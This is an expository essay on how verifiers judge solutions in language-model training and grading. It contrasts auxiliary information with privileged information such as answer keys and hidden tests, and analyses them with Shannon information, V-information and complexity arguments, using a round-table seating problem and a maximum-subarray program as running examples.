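# Privileged and Auxiliary Information for Verifiers: Why Some Checking Needs an Answer Key

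## Verifiers and the two kinds of information they can use

A verifier is any procedure, program, model or person that judges whether a proposed solution to a problem is correct. Examples include a teacher marking homework, a script that compares two numbers, and a language model that reads an argument and answers yes or no. Some verifiers have only the problem and the proposed solution. Others also have extra information, such as the official answer to a competition question, which can turn a judgement that would be hard for an expert into a comparison of two numbers. People who train and grade language models constantly rely on such information, though the terminology for it is new and somewhat muddled.

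We write x for the problem, y for the candidate solution (the answer, proof or program being judged), and v for the true verdict on whether y is correct, which a verifier's output may not match. Two small examples are enough for most purposes.

*Graders Should Cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) reprints the mathematics problem from a collection of school and competition questions. Eight people sit at a round table, and no two of Alice, Bob and Eve will sit next to each other. How many seatings are there, if rotations of the table count as the same seating? The answer is 1440. Suppose a candidate solution starts from all 5040 circular seatings, subtracts the 720 in which the three sit together in one block, and arrives at 4320. Its arithmetic is correct, but it rests on a misreading of the question, because it still counts seatings in which only Alice and Bob are neighbours. A verifier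 that has the correct answer can reject the solution immediately by comparing the two numbers, but without that answer it has to notice the misreading.

The programming problem asks for a program that reads a list of whole numbers and prints the largest sum of any unbroken stretch of at least one number. The problem statement includes a sample, or public test, in which the list 2, −5, 3, 4 should give 7. A candidate program keeps a running total, resets it to zero whenever it drops below zero, and remembers the best total so far, which starts at 0. It passes the sample, but the list −5, −2 is a counterexample because the program prints 0 when the right output is −2. Programming contest organisers would keep hidden tests, inputs with expected outputs that the contestant never sees, to catch this sort of mistake.

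*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes passing a check from being correct by using one symbol for true correctness and another for the reward observed during training. Public tests check only necessary conditions, so a failed test is good evidence of a bug, but a pass doesn't establish that the code is correct, as with the program above.

### Where the verdicts go

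One large consumer of verdicts is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), scores a language model's outputs with a second model that has learned to imitate human preferences. RLVR puts a checking function in its place. The model writes a candidate y for problem x, the function returns a reward r, and training makes rewarded outputs more likely. In symbols, training seeks the model π that maximises the average of

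r(x, y) − β · KL(π(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x)),

where KL measures how far π has drifted from a reference model π_ref and β sets the price of drifting. The formula makes r look like a function of problem and candidate alone. In practice the function usually reads something more: according to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the verifier either compares the response with a known solution or runs the code in it against tests. For the round-table problem that means a reward for 1440 and none for 4320.

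Verdicts are also used to pick the best of several samples. In Best-of-N, or rejection sampling, a model might write sixteen solutions to the same question, a verifier scores each, and the user gets the one with the top score. The answer key is normally missing here, since a user who had it would hardly need the samples. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared scoring with and without the reference answer on 104,160 responses to competition mathematics. A model given the question, response and reference answer reached an AUC of 0.983, where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct response scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. A model given only the question and response reached 0.871. Both models' scores were compared with a rule-based check of the outcome, which presumably favours the scorer with the reference answer. That scorer can't choose among samples when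 no reference answer exists, so it is useful only for diagnosing results afterwards.

Benchmark grading is the remaining common use, and the verifier nearly always has the answer key. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) lists a typical set of checks, used for both training rewards and evaluation: exact string comparison, a program that tests whether two mathematical expressions are equal, a language model that is given both the recorded and predicted answers, and running code on test cases. *AutoVerifier* (2026) describes an answer-checking system of the same kind and gives the usual name for this approach, reference-based verification, in which the verifier receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate response.

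An unaided, or reference-free, verifier has no recorded answer to check against. The prompts in *FUSE* (2026) show how different this is from checking with a reference. In one prompt, the model receives an extracted answer and the recorded one and has to decide only whether they are equivalent. In another, it has to score correctness "WITHOUT any ground-truth" and assume the solution is wrong until proven correct. Judging equivalence takes very little mathematics, while scoring without a reference may take all the mathematics in the problem.

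"Reference-free" usually means that a verifier doesn't use a reference answer when it checks a solution, but the term doesn't rule out using reference answers to build the verifier. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) forbids the verifier to consult the reference answer or a separately trained judge model, or to update the solver's weights. Yet one of the paper's two detectors was trained on examples labelled using reference answers.

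### Work done before the check

An answer key makes checking easy because someone has already done the work. The AI researcher Jason Wei made this point in July 2025 in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, an essay on tasks that are much easier to check than to solve. A sudoku, for example, takes far longer to solve than to check. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and checking the facts in an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei observes that someone can make a task easier to check by "front-load[ing]" research on it, after which any number of candidate answers can be checked easily. His examples are an answer key for a competition problem and test cases with ample coverage for a coding problem. Sometimes the preparation helps only partly. For the task "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players settles many answers,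 but an obscure name still takes some work to check.

Wei also makes a broader claim, which he calls verifier's law, that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI on it. "Verifiable" here means that people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict tracks quality closely, and the check can rank solutions by degree. An answer key lets a verifier check answers to the round-table problem quickly, in large numbers and with a clear verdict. It doesn't let the verifier rank wrong answers, because 1439 is no nearer to being right than 4320. Wei supports the law by pointing out that most benchmarks were easy to check and have been solved. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he also notes, a benchmark without most of these properties would struggle to become popular. The benchmarks are therefore almost all easy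 to check, and they provide little evidence about tasks that aren't.

Wei's account is about effort. It does not distinguish preparation the checker could repeat, such as compiling a list of Dutch footballers, from preparation the checker would not know how to do.

### Auxiliary and privileged information

Yegon Kim, a doctoral student at the Korean university KAIST, distinguishes auxiliary from privileged information in *Rethinking Verifiability*, an undated post on his personal site. Auxiliary information is material that the supervisor, the person or organisation the verifier works for, knows how to create from the problem x and the solution y alone. Privileged information helps with the judgement, but the supervisor does not know how to create it from x and y alone. Kim assumes that correctness depends only on x and y, so neither kind of information changes the true verdict. They affect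 only a limited verifier's ability to reach it.

His examples of auxiliary information include the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, and another model's critique of the solution. For code, a model can write tests from the problem statement, run the candidate on them, and keep the execution trace, a record of what the program did at each step. The answer 1440 and the contest organisers' hidden tests are privileged information. A test written by a model may look identical to a hidden test, but the supervisor of a hard problem cannot guarantee that its expected output is right.

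Kim's distinction comes from a personal blog post and is not standard terminology, and he uses the terms inconsistently. In one appendix he says that privileged information is unavailable at test time, when the model faces new problems, but he begins the next by saying that it is often available then. He also classifies an execution trace on supplied test cases as auxiliary information. If those tests are privileged, the trace cannot be purely auxiliary by his definition, because producing it requires them. He describes test cases themselves both as coming with a problem and as privileged. It is tidier to count public tests as part of x and only hidden tests as privileged.

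Because the definition includes the words "knows how", the boundary between privileged and auxiliary information depends on the supervisor. Kim writes that no program can verify a solution to a competition problem without the true answer. This seems fair if it means that no single program could do so for all such problems, but it is too strong for the round-table problem. There are only 5040 seatings, and a short program can list them all and count the 1440 that obey the rule. For a supervisor who can write that program and thinks it worth the trouble, the key is auxiliary, because the supervisor can make it from x. Someone running RLVR on many thousands of problems, with no such program for most of them, has to get the keys from whoever wrote the problems down with their answers.

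Kim uses the distinction to separate two situations in which people call a problem verifiable. In one, the problem that someone wants solved itself includes a way to check solutions. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, works on problems of this kind. It proposes solutions to a single problem, scores them, and evolves new ones from the results. Wei's example is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one. This requires no answer key, because a program can test whether the eleven fit and measure the outer hexagon.

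At other times a developer has a data set of related problems that a verifier can check using privileged information, trains a model on them, and hopes the skill carries over to new problems that have no answer key. RLVR works this way, and Kim treats RLHF as the special case in which the reward model sees only the output, with no privileged information. He regards both AlphaEvolve and RLVR as search, the first for a solution that passes the verifier and the second for a policy (a way of answering) whose solutions pass.

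A coding model may face both situations. It may train on problems with full tests and later be given a problem with only a written description, from which it must infer its own tests. Kim calls a check based on such inferred tests weak, meaning it is not equivalent to the true verdict. It can still guide a search, particularly if the problem splits into parts that have stronger checks.

### Three meanings of "privileged"

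Machine learning researchers used the word "privileged" before Kim did. Vashist and Vapnik (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, trace the idea to the afterword that Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, added to the second edition of his book *Estimation of Dependences Based on Empirical Data*, where he called it "learning using hidden information". It is now known as learning using privileged information, and Vapnik and Izmailov (2015) set out the framework in *Learning Using Privileged Information*. An ordinary learning program trains on pairs of descriptions and labels. In their framework, a teacher adds a third item, x*, to every training example, and the program must work without it after training. One of their examples is a program that sorts biopsy images into cancer and non-cancer. During training, it can also use a pathologist's written impressions of each image.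 During surgery, there is no time to consult the pathologist, so the program has only the image.

Vapnik and Izmailov use the support vector machine to explain how privileged information, which is available only during training, can help. This method separates two classes of examples by a boundary with the widest possible margin. If some boundary separates the classes perfectly, the gap between the error bound and its best value shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of training examples. If the classes overlap, the rate is only 1/√ℓ, so a guarantee that needs 320 examples when the classes are separable needs 100,000. They guess that this happens because overlap forces the method to estimate many more numbers. Besides those that fix the boundary, it needs one "slack" per example, which measures how badly that example violates the margin. A teacher who supplied the slacks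 would restore the fast rate. No real teacher knows them, but the privileged information x* may be enough to predict them, and the program would then learn which examples to let violate the margin.

In Vapnik's framework, the benefit is faster learning, and the finished program never reads x*. Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, still use "privileged information" in this sense, and stress that a useful x* does not guarantee a better program after deployment. A verifier with an answer key, by contrast, reads the key when it makes a judgement.

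Vapnik's sense is also used in the training of language models. In on-policy self-distillation, one model plays both teacher and student. As *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes it, the student receives only the problem, while the teacher also receives material such as a reference solution. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) gives the reference answer to the critic, a component that predicts rewards during training, but never to the model that writes the answers. Some of this material would not count as privileged for Kim. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) includes "majority-vote pseudo-solutions" among the privileged signals. These come from a vote among a model's own attempts and need no outside supervision, so a supervisor with the model and the problem can produce them.

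Zhou and colleagues borrow the word "privileged" from Vapnik and change its meaning. They study a language model that grades other models' responses, and they call information privileged if the grader receives it and the candidate models do not, whether or not any training takes place. Worked solutions, rating guidelines and descriptions of images all count, and each improved grading in their experiments. Earlier ratings also count, but the experiments used them only to write guidelines. *Gym-Anything* (2026), which tests AI agents on ordinary software, uses the word in much the same way. A coding agent reads the scripts that set up each task, extracts the facts that a grader will need, and passes them to the grader. Those facts are nearly privileged in Kim's sense too, because a supervisor who had only the task instruction and a record of the agent's actions could not read the scripts. But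 the coding agent may also search online for the correct facts, and a supervisor could often do the same search.

If the supervisor in an RLVR run cannot derive the answer 1440, that answer is privileged in all three senses, because it is unavailable when the trained model is deployed, the solver never receives it, and the supervisor could not have produced it. This overlap is probably why the senses are often confused. From here on, "privileged" has only Kim's sense.

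The definitions differ on a case from Zhou and colleagues' own experiments on Vibe-Eval, a benchmark of questions about images. They asked Google's Gemini Pro to caption each image in detail, edited the captions by hand for accuracy, and gave them to the grader. The candidate models did not receive the captions, so Zhou and colleagues count them as privileged. They are not privileged in Vapnik's sense, because nobody trained the grader on them and then took them away, although a caption could easily serve as the pathologist's report does in another design. For Kim, the unedited caption is auxiliary, because the image is part of the problem x and a supervisor with access to Gemini Pro knows how to turn it into a caption.

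The hand editing complicates this. As far as the paper describes, the editors had no secret source, and a person can correct a caption by looking at the same image. A supervisor who can pay an editor for every question can therefore produce the edited caption from x, so it is still auxiliary, though it costs more than the model's draft. A supervisor with a million images and no editors can produce only the draft.

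## Why an answer key helps although it adds no information in Shannon's sense

A caption, a critique or an answer key gives a verifier no information in the standard mathematical sense. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, counts something as information only if it reduces uncertainty, and the problem and the candidate solution already determine the verdict. This is true even of the number 1440, which settles the round-table problem immediately. Its usefulness must come from what the verifier is able to do with the material it has.

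### Entropy and the data-processing inequality

Take a model whose candidate solutions are correct 30 per cent of the time. Capital letters will stand for quantities that vary from case to case, so V is the verdict on a candidate picked at random. Shannon gave an outcome of probability p a "surprisal" of log₂(1/p) bits. A verdict of "correct" therefore has a surprisal of 1.74 bits, and a verdict of "wrong" has 0.51. The entropy H(V) is the average surprisal:

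H(V) = 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.7 × 0.51 ≈ 0.88 bits.

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that entropy is also a lower bound on the average length of a message that communicates the outcome. No code could report a long run of these verdicts in fewer than 0.88 bits per verdict on average.

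The conditional entropy H(V | Y) is the uncertainty about V that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. Subtracting it from H(V) gives the mutual information I(V; Y), which measures how much Y reveals about V.

Now suppose someone produces Z from Y alone, by any calculation, with or without coin tosses. The data-processing inequality states that I(V; Z) ≤ I(V; Y), and the proof takes one line:

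H(V | Y) = H(V | Y, Z) ≤ H(V | Z).

The equality holds because Z is made from Y alone, so a person who already has Y learns nothing more about V from Z. The inequality holds because extra knowledge cannot raise average uncertainty. For example, a reader cannot learn more about a crime from a summary of a witness statement than from the statement itself.

In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Kim applies this to auxiliary information. In his account, the problem x and the candidate y determine the verdict v, and a critique z is also derived from x and y. For a given problem, this gives a chain z → y → v, in which z is related to v only through y. The critique therefore cannot reveal more about the verdict than the candidate does. Kim says it helps a limited verifier by supplying results that take a great deal of computation to obtain.

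The inequality also applies to several verifiers working together. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves that if they all read the same evidence, no way of combining them can beat the best decision that the evidence allows, a limit Aksu calls an information ceiling. When the evidence is the problem and the candidate, however, the best possible decision is always right, so the ceiling is 100 per cent. Aksu also infers that checks which re-read the same signal are redundant. This is true of a check that merely repeats an earlier one, but it is too strong for verifiers of limited ability. One verifier might check the arithmetic in the 4320 solution and miss the mistake, while another reads the same page, lists the seatings and finds it.

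### The key adds nothing either

Kim states the result only for auxiliary information, and a reader might suppose that an answer key escapes it, since the supervisor did not compute the key from x and y. It does not escape. If problem and candidate fix the verdict, then H(V | X, Y) = 0. Write K for the key. Entropy is never negative here and extra knowledge cannot raise it, so

0 ≤ H(V | X, Y, K) ≤ H(V | X, Y) = 0.

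The information that K adds for someone who has the problem and the candidate, I(V; K | X, Y), is zero, because it is the difference between two quantities that are both zero. This holds wherever K came from, whether it is the number 1440, the contest organisers' hidden tests, an expert's proof or tomorrow's newspaper. Shannon's measure therefore does not distinguish an execution trace from an answer key, and it cannot explain why a supervisor can make the trace in a few seconds but has to get the key from whoever set the problem.

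Logicians who study knowledge have a similar difficulty, because on the usual formal account an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. A person who knows the axioms of arithmetic would also know every theorem that follows from them. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* calls this implicit knowledge and distinguishes it from explicit knowledge, which is limited to facts whose truth the agent can compute. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* represents what an agent can compute by an algorithm that returns "Yes", "No" or "?", and calls the algorithm sound if its definite answers are never wrong. A sound verifier that can only check arithmetic has to return "?" for the 4320 solution. With the key and a rule for comparing numbers, it can return "No", a verdict it already knew implicitly.

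What separates the two kinds of information is thus the set of procedures that the supervisor has and can afford.

### Information for a verifier with limited means

Shannon's measure describes an observer who can carry out any calculation. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) replaced this observer with one who has a limited set of prediction methods. They call this set a predictive family and write it as 𝒱, hence the name V-information. This report writes the family as F because V already stands for the verdict.

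Each method f in F takes some side information S, or none, and returns a probability for every outcome. Xu and colleagues require that the observer can always ignore the side information, so that any forecast it could make with S is also available without it. The counterpart of conditional entropy is then the lowest average surprisal that any method in the family can achieve:

H_F(V | S) = min over f in F of the average of log₂(1 / f[S](V)),

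where f[S](V) is the probability that f gave to the verdict that turned out to be true. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, since the family may only approach it.) The V-information from S to V is H_F(V) − H_F(V | S). If F contains every possible function, both quantities become Shannon's.

Their main example is a message encrypted with RSA. An observer with unlimited computing power could break the cipher, so for that observer the encrypted text reveals exactly as much about the message's topic as the plain text does. For an observer whose family contains only ordinary methods of language processing, the encrypted text reveals almost nothing, so decrypting it creates usable information. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) denies that there is any violation, because processing only makes existing information easier to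 use. They disagree only about wording, since the inequality holds for Shannon information but not for V-information.

To value an answer key, we need to know what it contributes beyond the problem and the candidate. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, supply the right form. They wanted to know what the inner layers of a language model reveal about grammar beyond what the words alone reveal, so they subtracted one conditional quantity from another. For a key, this gives

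I_F(K → V | X, Y) = H_F(V | X, Y) − H_F(V | X, Y, K).

A verifier that can compare two numbers but cannot do the mathematics has no way to tell correct candidates from incorrect ones without a key. The best it can do is assign every candidate a 30 per cent chance of being correct. Its uncertainty H_F(V | X, Y) is then 0.88 bits, the same as if it had never seen the candidate. With the key, it can compare the two numbers and be certain, so H_F(V | X, Y, K) is zero. The key therefore removes 0.88 bits of uncertainty for this verifier, although it removes none for Shannon's ideal observer, for whom H(V | X, Y) is already zero.

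A fallible critique would remove less uncertainty than the key. Suppose it recommends accepting 80 per cent of correct candidates and 20 per cent of wrong ones, the rates in a worked example by Aksu. By Bayes' rule, a recommendation to accept multiplies the odds of correctness by 0.8/0.2 = 4, raising them from 3:7 to 12:7, or a probability of 63 per cent. A recommendation to reject lowers the probability to about 10 per cent. On average, the verifier still has 0.65 bits of uncertainty after the critique, which has therefore removed 0.24 bits, whereas the key would have removed all 0.88.

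These are averages over many candidates. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes V-information as an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information" and also defines a version for a single case. The verifier already gave 70 per cent probability to the true verdict on the 4320 solution, so the key removes only 0.51 bits of surprisal. For a correct candidate, it removes 1.74 bits. The figure for a single case can be negative if the model would have done better by ignoring what it received.

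A hint that carries more bits can be less useful. Yueksel (2026), in *Verification with Transfer*, points out that no single number, including mutual information, ranks sources of side information for every task. In the round-table problem, suppose one hint is that the answer ends in 0 and another is that it is below 2000. If every whole number from 1 to 5040 were equally likely beforehand, the first hint would carry 3.3 bits and the second 1.3. But the wrong answer, 4320, also ends in 0, so only the second hint rules it out.

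Finzi and colleagues go further by limiting the observer's running time and charging for the length of its program. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, they pick the one that minimises

|P| + the average of log₂(1/P(X)),

where |P| is the program's length in bits and P(X) is the probability it gives to the data. The average surprisal under this program is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that stays unpredictable at that level of computation. The program's length is what they call epiplexity, the structure that the observer can extract. They also define conditional versions, which cover cases such as predicting a label from an image, and predicting a verdict from a problem and a candidate has the same form.

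Finzi and colleagues' clearest example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed of k bits into a much longer string of n bits. The Shannon entropy of the string is only k bits, because the seed determines everything. Yet they prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length), the time-bounded entropy is close to the full n bits. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. An observer who has the seed can run the generator and predict every bit, and an answer key helps a verifier in the same way.

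None of these measures separates auxiliary from privileged information on its own. V-information measures an item's value once the verifier has it, so a flawless critique would be worth the same 0.88 bits as the key. We can account for the item's source by replacing the verifier's family with a wider one that contains everything the supervisor knows how to do within its budget. Relative to the wider family, auxiliary information is worth nothing, because the supervisor could have made and used it anyway. Only privileged information still has a positive value. Kim does not put his distinction this way, and the translation assumes that the budget covers both making an item and using it. But it does explain how an item can be valuable to a verifier and worthless to its supervisor.

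### Affordable, out of reach and undetermined

Material that would help to settle a verdict comes in three grades.

The supervisor can compute some of it from x and y with acceptable effort. Examples are the trace of a program running on a public test and, for a supervisor who can write a program that lists the seatings, the number 1440.

Other material is determined by the problem and the candidate, but a supervisor can't compute it because that would take too much computation or nobody knows a method. In *Complexity in the Universe*, the physicist Charles Bennett calls objects that embody a long computation "logically deep". His tentative example is the second million digits of pi. They look random, and no known small program prints them quickly, but a small, slow program can compute pi and discard the first million digits. (A modern computer does this in seconds, so a supervisor could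 now compute these digits, though not digits far enough along.) An answer key can be deep in much the same way, because it can be short but take a long time to work out.

Sometimes no general method exists for computing an answer, even though the answer is fixed. The shortest program that prints a given string has a definite length, but no procedure computes that length for every string. Bennett notes that anyone can prove a string compressible by showing a short program for it, whereas there is no general way to prove a string random. A short program can therefore serve as an answer key only for the claim that a string is compressible.

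The last grade is undetermined material, which is not a function of x and y. If the problem is to say whether it will rain in Seoul on Friday and the candidate answer is yes, no amount of thought about those two sentences yields the verdict. H(V | X, Y) is above zero, and Friday's weather record supplies information in Shannon's sense. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) draws the same distinction between further search, which can bring out consequences already implicit in fixed data, and observation or intervention, which can supply new empirical input.

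Shannon's measure can distinguish undetermined material from the rest, but it doesn't distinguish material a verifier can feasibly compute from material that would take too much computation. Kim's distinction is between these last two kinds. He assumes that x and y determine the verdict, so his account doesn't cover undetermined verdicts.

Hidden tests fall into more than one of these grades. The problem statement does not determine which inputs the contest organisers chose, but the verdict does not depend on that choice, and the statement determines the right output for each legal input. For the largest-sum problem, a supervisor could compute those outputs with a slow program that tries every stretch of the list, but for a hard problem, computing them may be infeasible.

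### The argument for privileged information

The case for saying that some checking needs privileged information has three premises.

1. The problem and the candidate solution together fix whether the candidate is correct.
2. The supervisor has no affordable way to compute that verdict from the two of them.
3. The answer key supplies an affordable way, namely comparing the candidate's answer with the recorded one.

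It follows that the key is privileged. If the supervisor could produce the key from the problem with little computation, it could then make the comparison and reach the verdict within its computing limits, which the second premise rules out. A supervisor who wants a reliable verdict therefore has to get something from outside, though a trusted proof or another person's program might serve as well as this key. The first premise keeps the argument from being trivial, because without it the key might help simply by supplying a fact that the problem left out, as the weather record does.

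Each premise can be challenged. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the first by proving that where people disagree about what is correct, no deterministic verifier that reads only the problem and the answer can be perfectly accurate. The second is open to doubt because the supervisor's lack of a method may be temporary, as a stronger model may soon produce the key from the problem. The third is open to doubt because a key can be wrong, and a candidate can reach 1440 by a faulty argument, which comparing answers would not reveal.

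### Is the distinction only about compute?

A more general objection is that the difference between privileged and auxiliary information is only a matter of compute. On this view, a large enough computer would make every key to a well-posed problem auxiliary, and calling a key "privileged" only means that the answer takes a lot of compute to find.

The complaint is correct for a supervisor who has a slow method and lacks the money to run it. But the method matters as much as the computer. If thirty people sit at the round table instead of eight, there are about 8.8 × 10³⁰ seatings to check against the same rule about Alice, Bob and Eve. A computer that listed a billion of them every second would need some 280 trillion years. Someone who thinks of seating the other 27 people first, in 26! ways, and then putting the three into different gaps between them, in 27 × 26 × 25 ways, can get the answer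 in a minute with a pocket calculator. The supervisors differ in what they know, and the one without the key may well have the better computer.

For any single problem, a fast program for the answer exists, because some program just prints the right number and stops. But equally short programs print the wrong numbers, so knowing that the right program exists doesn't help find it. According to Yueksel, if all k-bit answers are equally likely, a learner whose only help is a verifier that accepts or rejects whole answers needs up to 2^k − 1 checks to be certain of the right one. For a contest with 1,024 possible answers, that is 1,023 checks, which any computer can manage. But this assumes a verifier that can tell whether an answer is right. A supervisor without the key doesn't have one, so more compute produces the 1,024 guesses faster without showing which to keep.

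*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) uses prime numbers to make a related point. The largest prime known at the time was 2^43112609 − 1. "The first prime larger than 2^43112609 − 1" doesn't break that record, even though it picks out exactly one number and a simple program is guaranteed to find that number eventually. The paper's proposed explanation is that we know an efficient algorithm that writes out the digits of the record prime, but none that provably does so for the next one. By this standard, a proof of Cramér's conjecture, which limits the gaps between neighbouring primes, would make the next prime a known prime without any improvement in computers.

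Even where the difference is only in the amount of computation needed, it can still be important. Cryptography depends on such differences, since an eavesdropper with unlimited computation could read RSA messages. Small differences, such as between n steps and 2n, depend heavily on the technology of the day. The difference between a polynomial and an exponential number of steps depends on it much less. It also captures distinctions that the difference between finite and infinite computation misses, such as the one between finding a solution and checking it.

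Kim's boundary is less robust than that, because it depends on a budget and on what a particular supervisor knows. Usually no one can prove that a method within that budget doesn't exist, since mathematicians have not even settled whether every solution that is quick to check is also quick to find. The second premise should therefore be read as the claim that a particular supervisor currently has no method within its budget. This explains why the supervisor needs a key today, but doesn't guarantee that the key will stay privileged.

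## Competition mathematics: checking a short answer without the key

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for secondary-school students whose problems are often used to test language models. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Kim argues in *Rethinking Verifiability* that without the key, such an answer is almost as hard to verify as to find, because a verifier gets most of its help from the derivation and little from the final number. A standard argument from complexity theory makes this claim precise and shows where it fails.

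### Turning a checker into a solver

Suppose a supervisor has a perfect checker that takes a problem and a bare number and always returns the right verdict. The supervisor can then solve any AIME problem by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on until the checker accepts. This takes at most 999 checks, because if 999 numbers fail, the remaining one must be right. If all answers are equally likely, the average is about 500. Going the other way, anyone who can solve the problem can check a candidate by solving it and comparing two numbers. If C is the cost of the cheapest perfect check and S is the cost of the cheapest solution, then

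S / 999 ≤ C ≤ S + one comparison.

"Almost as hard" therefore means within a factor of about a thousand. Complexity theorists would call that close, since they study problems whose solving time can double each time the input grows by one symbol, but the gap matters more to a person. AIME contestants have three hours for fifteen problems, or twelve minutes each, so under the inequality a check could take less than a second. But if the fastest method a supervisor knows would take a week to solve a problem, the supervisor can't know a perfect check of bare answers that takes less than about ten minutes.

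The argument also holds only if the checker is perfect, or nearly so. A checker that accepts every right answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones would, if run on all thousand numbers, accept the right answer and about ten others, so it wouldn't solve the problem. Yet it would be excellent for judging a model that is right 30 per cent of the time, because about 98 per cent of the answers it accepted would be correct. The inequality therefore doesn't rule out a good but imperfect checker that takes little compute.

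MathArena, a platform that tests language models on mathematics, takes some of its problems from a website that accepts or rejects submitted answers but keeps the correct ones private. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how the platform's operators submitted the models' answers there by hand. Models now solve these problems regularly, and the operators have collected the correct answer to every one in the benchmark. Once the website accepts an answer, the operators can use it as a key and check later answers against it.

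### Longer answers, and answers that can be put back into the question

Yueksel's bound of 2^k − 1 checks for a k-bit answer grows quickly with k. An AIME answer has just under ten bits. At 20 bits the bound is about a million checks, and at 64 bits it is 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which would take a computer making a billion checks a second about 585 years. Dividing S by a number that large leaves almost no lower limit on C, so for long answers the argument allows checking to take far less computation than solving.

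Yueksel also proves that a learner who makes n checks and then guesses can cover at most n + 1 answers, so 99 checks on an AIME problem give a 10 per cent chance of success if all answers are equally likely. Each well-chosen bit of outside information roughly halves the number of checks needed for certainty. Learning that the answer is even, for example, leaves 499 checks.

Some answers can be checked by substitution. If the problem is to find the whole number x for which x³ + x = 40,707,928, a verifier can put 344 into the equation, do two multiplications and an addition, and accept it without a key. The inequality still holds here, and it implies that a computer can also solve the problem with little computation, by trying every number. With longer answers, checking can still take little computation while solving takes a great deal. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues,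 2025) gives the example of factorisation, where proposed factors are far easier to multiply than to find.

Substitution confirms only that the candidate satisfies the equation. It would show that 344 is a root, but not that it is the largest or only root. Competition questions often ask for a count, a minimum or a sum over all solutions, and the round-table problem has no equation into which a verifier could substitute 1440.

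Whether a verifier can use a shortcut can also depend on what it knows. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 language models on nine benchmarks and found that verification helped more with Sudoku than with matrix multiplication. They say a completed Sudoku grid is quick to check, whereas a matrix product offers "no such shortcut". But a computer can check a claimed product AB = C with a fast test that Rūsiņš Freivalds found in the 1970s, which multiplies both sides by a random vector and compares the results. Each run catches a wrong product at least half the time and takes much less computation than multiplying the matrices. A model that works through the multiplication in text won't benefit from this unless it comes up with the test.

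### Can a program produce the key?

Kim's claim that no program can verify a competition answer without the key was too strong for the round-table problem, and there are simpler counterexamples. How many whole numbers from 1 to 1000 are divisible by exactly one of 3 and 5? One line of the programming language Python counts them:

`sum((n % 3 == 0) != (n % 5 == 0) for n in range(1, 1001))`

The result is 401. The key is auxiliary for a supervisor who can write that line, even if the answer is also printed in the back of a book.

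Whoever writes the program must still read the question correctly. Someone who reads "exactly one" as "at least one" will write an equally short program and get 467. If a language model writes the program, it may misread the question in the same way as the model that wrote the candidate solution, and then the two wrong numbers will agree. A key from the people who set the problem doesn't have this weakness, although it has others.

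A loop like this works because there are only a thousand cases. Suppose the question is instead how many positive whole numbers n make n² + 45 a perfect square. A search up to a million finds 2, 6 and 22, which suggests that the answer is 3, but no search, however long, can rule out a larger n by itself. Algebra can, because the gap between n² and the next square is 2n + 1, which exceeds 45 for every n above 22. Checking the numbers from 1 to 22 is therefore enough to prove that the answer is 3.

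Stopping a search early can give a badly wrong answer. The equation x² − 61y² = 1 has infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, but the smallest has y = 226,153,980. A program that tried the first million values of y would find nothing, and a supervisor might conclude that there were no solutions. Yet a verifier could quickly check a proposed solution by substitution.

Questions about all real numbers have the same difficulty, since evaluating x + 9/x at a million positive points can suggest that the minimum is 6 but leaves the values between those points unchecked. Alfred Tarski found a procedure that uses algebra instead of search to decide any statement built from polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers, though its running time grows very fast as variables are added. Whole numbers have no equivalent procedure, because no program can decide, for every polynomial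 equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof of this in 1970.

Competition problems are more manageable than this, because problem setters choose questions with a known and fairly short solution. A supervisor's main concern is whether someone can turn the question into a finite computation, which is most of the mathematical work in the harder problems.

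### What a chain of thought adds

A language model usually writes out its reasoning along with its answer, so the verifier can check the reasoning too. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats solving as searching for a chain of deductions from the premises to the conclusion, and verifying as checking a chain that already exists. If a solution had ten steps, with five plausible moves at each, a solver might have to search almost ten million chains, while the verifier would check ten steps.

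In the round-table problem, for example, seating the other five people first and then placing the remaining three in the gaps between them gives 4! × (5 × 4 × 3) = 1440. A verifier that would never have found this method can still follow each step.

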